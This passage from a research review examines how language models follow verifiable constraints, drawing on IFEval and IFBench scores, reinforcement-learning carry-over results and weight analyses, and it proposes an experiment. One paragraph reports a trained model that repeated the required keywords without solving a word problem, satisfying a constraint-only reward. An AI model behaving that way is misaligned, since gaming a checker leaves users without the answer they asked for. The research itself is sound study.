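Behavioural studies have the same weakness when they name rules after seeing the results. Vasileva gave models 444 prompts with contradictory constraints and recorded which one they gave up. When a required word contained a banned letter, the models never kept the ban, which the paper explains with the rule that concrete inclusion beats abstract avoidance. When the prompt required numbers and banned digits, they kept the ban 91 percent of the time and never met the requirement, which the paper explains with the rule that prohibition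 beats requirement. Each rule fits its own case but would not have predicted the result in the other. A list of skills written down beforehand would have to give a prediction for both cases.

A compositional account makes testable predictions if researchers assign skills to constraints before collecting any data, preferably with several people doing so independently, and do not change the list after seeing the results.

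| Prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Transfer follows shared skills | Probes transfer no better between constraints with a listed skill in common than between other constraints |
| Erasing a skill harms the constraints that use it | Deleting a counting direction while the model writes damages lowercase and word limits equally, or leaves most counting constraints intact |
| Vectors can be added | Vectors for constraints with no common skill interfere as much as those for constraints that share several |
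| Joint success follows shared skills | Failures are no more correlated for constraints with a common skill, once pairs that depend on the same feature of the text are left out |
| New combinations need no training | A model that meets each part reliably fails when a new constraint calls for both |

Counting is a good skill to test first because at least nine of IFEval's 25 instruction types require it: those that involve words, sentences, paragraphs, bullet points, placeholders, highlighted sections, a letter, a keyword and capitalised words. There are about two million ways to choose nine types from 25, so these nine would very rarely be the most similar group by chance.

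A failed prediction for one skill would not refute the account, because the researcher may have named the wrong skill. But if skill lists drawn up in advance kept predicting no better than random groups, the formula would only describe similarities after they had been measured. The result so far on joint success leans against the account, since constraints of the same kind failed together barely more often than others did. Vasileva's 36 constraints allow a fuller test if the pairs are first sorted by listed skill and by the feature of the text they depend on.

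## Whether training on some constraints carries over to new ones

On the compositional account, a model can meet a constraint it hasn't practised if it already has the skills the constraint requires. Researchers can test this from behaviour alone by training a model on one set of constraints and testing it on others. If all constraints depend on one mechanism, practice with lowercase and word limits should strengthen it and so help with fixed endings, but if each constraint has its own mechanism, the practice should not help. This test measures whether the model follows constraints, which probes do not, but it can't locate a mechanism in the model.

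### Scores on unfamiliar constraints

IFEval is a poor source of unfamiliar constraints because developers train on its 25 types. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, a paper from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, gives the example of Nemotron-4 340B, whose developers made training data by attaching IFEval's constraint types to synthetic requests. The paper therefore introduced a new benchmark, IFBench, in 2025. It has 58 constraints that a program can check, such as "no two consecutive words can share the same first letter" or a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Each prompt adds one or two of these constraints to one of 300 requests that real users sent to a chatbot.

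When IFBench came out, many leading models scored above 80 percent on IFEval, including some with only 2 billion parameters. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet all scored below 50 percent on IFBench. The IFBench paper concludes that most models overfit to IFEval's constraints. But IFBench also uses deliberately hard constraints, such as allowing only words whose length is a prime number. Even a model trained on neither benchmark would find it easier to avoid commas, as one IFEval constraint requires, so the gap in scores reflects both how unfamiliar and how difficult IFBench's constraints are.

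The gap has since narrowed. *IFBench Benchmark*, a leaderboard from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, listed Grok 4.3 first in autumn 2026 with 83.3 percent, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 at 82.9 percent. The differences between these three models mean little because Artificial Analysis uses only 294 prompts, with five attempts at each. The best IFEval score in November 2026 was 96.8 percent, according to LLM Reference's *IFEval*, which collects published results. The best scores on the two benchmarks are still about 13 points apart, though they come from different testers and probably different models.

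Some strong models were much further behind. In May 2026 Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI) reported scores of 75.9 percent for GPT-5.5 and 54.3 to 58.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, although Opus 4.7 was near the top of Artificial Analysis's general ranking. In the same report, Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis explained that instruction following rarely improves as a by-product of training on coding and tool use. In June Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped IFBench from its ranking because it no longer separated the leading models well enough.

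These scores also no longer reliably measure carry-over, because IFBench's constraints and checking programs have been public since 2025 and any developer could have trained on them. The controlled experiments from 2025 are more informative because the researchers knew what they had trained on.

### Training on other constraints

The IFBench paper adds 29 constraints for training to IFEval's 25 and uses reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a program scores each answer by checking its constraints, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. The table shows the success rates of three chat models, and its last two columns show the percentage of the original failures that training removed.

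| Starting model | IFEval (trained on) | IFBench (not trained on) | IFEval failures removed | IFBench failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 81.1 → 92.2 | 25.2 → 44.6 | 59% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.7 → 89.1 | 31.3 → 45.9 | 57% | 21% |
| OLMo 2 | 61.7 → 74.5 | 16.7 → 44.6 | 33% | 33% |

Success on the new constraints rose by 15 to 28 points, which is hard to reconcile with fully separate mechanisms. The extent of the carry-over depends on the measure. In all three models, the new constraints gained at least as many points as the familiar ones, but in two models training removed a much smaller share of the failures on new constraints. IFEval also understates the benefit of direct training, because the models had probably trained on similar constraints before the experiment.

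Carry-over also varied between runs. Another reinforcement learning run, part of a comparison of two training methods, started from the same Tülu model. It reached 89.65 percent on IFEval, close to the 92.2 in the table, but only 30.6 percent on IFBench. These are strict scores, which may explain a little of the difference between runs. One model can evidently get almost as good as another at the trained constraints while learning much less that helps with new ones.

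Several other results bear on what carries over:

- Training prompts with up to five or six constraints gave better results on IFBench than prompts with fewer, although IFBench prompts have at most two. Practice at coordinating constraints may help even when there are few to coordinate.
- Adding more IFEval constraints to the 29 new ones raised IFEval scores but had less effect on IFBench. This is what one would expect if the 29 had already strengthened most of what the constraints share.
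- Carry-over was incomplete even within a single constraint. Models that practised sentence limits of 20 to 40, and similarly shifted ranges for other constraints, did consistently worse on IFEval's usual ranges than models that had practised those ranges.

The researchers also left one category of IFEval constraints out of training at a time. Overall IFEval accuracy barely changed without the letter-case or format constraints and fell most without the length or keyword constraints. Case and format might benefit from practice on other constraints, but the Tülu model also had much less room to improve on format, since it already met 94.2 percent of format constraints before training and only 68.6 percent of length constraints.

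### What partial carry-over implies

The formula from the compositional account gives each hypothesis a definite prediction. Suppose that training strengthens every skill the trained constraints use, all by the same factor, and leaves everything else unchanged. Let $J$ be the set of those skills. For a constraint $d$ outside the training set, the share of its signal that training strengthens is

$$f_d = \frac{\sum_{j \in J} a_{dj}^2}{\lVert v_d \rVert^2}$$

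with the skill weights $a_{dj}$ and the constraint's direction $v_d$ as before.

$f_d$ is 1 for every new constraint if all constraints share one subspace, and 0 if each has a separate one. If they share only a core, $f_d$ lies in between, and it is similar for all constraints if the core makes up a similar part of each. On the compositional account, $f_d$ differs from one constraint to the next. In the earlier example, a word limit uses counting and stopping on cue. Training on word limits alone then gives $f_d = 0.5$ for a fixed ending, which also needs stopping on cue, and $f_d = 0$ for a comma ban.

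Partial carry-over on average therefore fits both a shared core and the compositional account. Differences in the gains between constraints could distinguish the two. IFBench has results for four of its seven constraint groups, shown here for the Tülu model.

| Group | Constraints | Before | After | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, such as alternating odd and even syllable counts | 13 | 7.0 | 48.1 | 44% |
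| Format, such as nested brackets | 14 | 35.2 | 64.3 | 45% |
| Sentence, such as each one longer than the last | 3 | 13.3 | 36.7 | 27% |
| Count, such as a minimum number of pronouns | 9 | 45.3 | 53.1 | 14% |

The uneven gains are evidence against a shared core that accounts for most of the ability to follow constraints. They also don't fit a simple compositional account, in which that ability is a list of separate skills. The training constraints most obviously exercised counting, with targets for letters, words, sentences and paragraphs, but the count group improved least. Counting pronouns also requires recognising them, a skill the training constraints didn't cover, but using this to defend the compositional account would again mean naming a skill after seeing the results.

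### Rival explanations

Some of the "new" constraints closely resemble the training constraints. One, which requires a keyword at a specific position in a specific sentence, appears in both sets with almost the same wording. Another training constraint is to include a palindrome, while IFBench requires at least ten. At least five of the 13 constraints in the words group closely resemble a training constraint, which could explain part of that group's large gain. Resemblance can't explain everything, because the count group also has constraints similar to those in training, such as IFBench's word range, which is much like IFEval's word limits.

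Training may also change how much answer quality a model gives up to follow constraints. When a constraint makes a good answer difficult, a reward that checks only constraints favours giving up a lot. The Tülu model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3 after training. In one case, a trained model had to solve a word problem about a flower shop and include certain keywords, and it repeated the keywords over and over without solving the problem. A model that learned to put constraints first would improve on new constraints without becoming better at counting, formatting or the other skills they require.

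To restore the balance, the researchers added a reward for answering the request well. The AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score ended at 30, so most of the carry-over was lost. That would fit the explanation based on priorities, but the comparison run without the added reward ended at almost the same IFBench score, 30.6. The two runs also differed in other ways, so the cause is unclear.

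The remaining alternative explanation for why training carries over to new constraints is that it makes a model overlook less of its prompt. The model would then overlook fewer constraints of any kind, even if it represents each one in its own subspace. A study of the weights provides evidence for this explanation.

### Where training changes the model

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MulDimIF*, generated 7,906 training prompts with constraints on content, format, language and length. They used the same kind of reinforcement learning, rewarding each answer by the number of constraints it met. They trained models of 8 and 14 billion parameters in six setups, training the Qwen3 models both with and without written reasoning.

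The models improved by 21 to 52 points on new prompts from the same generator, but by only 0 to 18 points on IFEval. Llama 3.1 8B went from 36.2 to 88.1 percent on the generator's prompts and from 70.8 to 79.1 percent on IFEval. Qwen3 14B with reasoning gained 21 points on the generator's prompts and none on IFEval. The IFEval gains were low partly because starting scores were high, above 82 percent for all the Qwen3 models. But Llama had more room to improve, and IFEval shares several constraints with the training data, including keywords, capitals and word limits. Much of what Llama learned therefore seems specific to the generator's prompts, perhaps to their phrasing or to what their checking programs accept.

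Ye and colleagues measured how much training changed the weights in each part of the model, relative to their original size. The attention modules changed most, and the changes were fairly even across layers. In a few examples, they also estimated how much each word of the prompt influenced the answer. After training, words such as "5 words" or "capitalized" had more influence and irrelevant words had less. They conclude that the gains come mainly from attention, which became better at focusing on constraints.

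I think it is plausible but unproven that the changes to the attention weights caused the gains. Common training algorithms move all weights by roughly similar amounts, so a module with small weights can show a large relative change without mattering more. The researchers did not restore the old attention weights to see whether the gains disappeared. The worked cases illustrate the change but are too few to establish it.

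Later results are more mixed. *Weight Patching* traced the constraint signal mainly to neurons in early layers, which seems to contradict the finding that training mainly changes attention. But it compared base models with instruction-tuned ones, while the models in *MulDimIF* were already instruction-tuned. Instruction tuning may first build neurons that detect constraints, and further training may then make attention heads use their signal more. Training on length targets also strengthened the signal for an answer's length, so it can change the model's representations as well as its attention.

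A researcher could partly settle what carries over by copying only the changes in attention weights from a constraint-trained model into the original, then testing the result on both trained and new constraints. If those changes accounted for the gains on new constraints but not for all the gains on trained ones, the part that carries over would be a better ability to read constraints.

### Connecting behaviour to representation

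None of these training studies measured whether constraints share a subspace, and the subspace studies did not train models on some constraints and test them on others. An experiment combining the two would first measure the overlap between constraints, then train on some of them and check whether the overlap predicts carry-over to the rest.

1. **Choose the constraints.** Take about 60, assign skills to each in advance, and attach all of them to the same base requests. Hold out some whole skill groups and some single members of the other groups, and mark any held-out constraint that closely resembles a training constraint.
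2. **Measure the original model.** For each held-out constraint, record the success rate, the transfer of probes from the training constraints, and the overlap score with their subspaces. Use one layer for all constraints, with the baselines for overlap described earlier.
3. **Train.** Use reinforcement learning with checkable rewards on the training constraints. Train a second copy for the same number of steps on questions about details in long prompts, with no constraints, to see how much better reading achieves.
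4. **Measure again.** Apply the old probes without retraining them, then train new ones. Run both versions of the model over the same supplied answers as well as their own, because a model that succeeds more often gives the probes a different mix of examples.
5. **Intervene.** Remove the directions that trained and held-out constraints share while the trained model writes, and check whether the gains on held-out constraints disappear.

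| Explanation | Gain on held-out constraints | Overlap and transfer |
|---|---|---|
| One shared subspace | Similar to the gain on trained constraints, allowing for difficulty | High for every pair before training |
| Shared core | Partial, and similar across constraints | Moderate for every pair before training |
| Compositional account | Large where a skill is shared, otherwise small | High only between constraints that share a skill, and predicts the gain |
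| Separate subspaces | None | At chance before and after |
| Better reading of the prompt | Broad, and also present in the second copy | Does not predict the gain |

Even if the constraints' subspaces were separate in the original model, training could pull them together because it rewards compliance with every constraint in the same way. An increase in overlap after training would show that a model can learn a shared representation, but not that it had one before. The overlap measured before training is therefore the better one to test as a predictor of carry-over to new constraints, and the overlap afterwards helps explain how the gain came about.

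The number of held-out constraints limits what the experiment can detect. With 12, the correlation between overlap and gain would have to exceed about 0.58 to be significant at the 5 percent level; with 58, it would have to exceed about 0.26. IFBench has enough constraints but only about five to ten prompts for each, so a single constraint's success rate is mostly noise. With 100 prompts for each constraint, the standard error would be at most 5 percentage points. The Allen Institute for AI has released its training constraints, prompts and checking programs, so most of the new work would be writing matched prompts and measuring activations.
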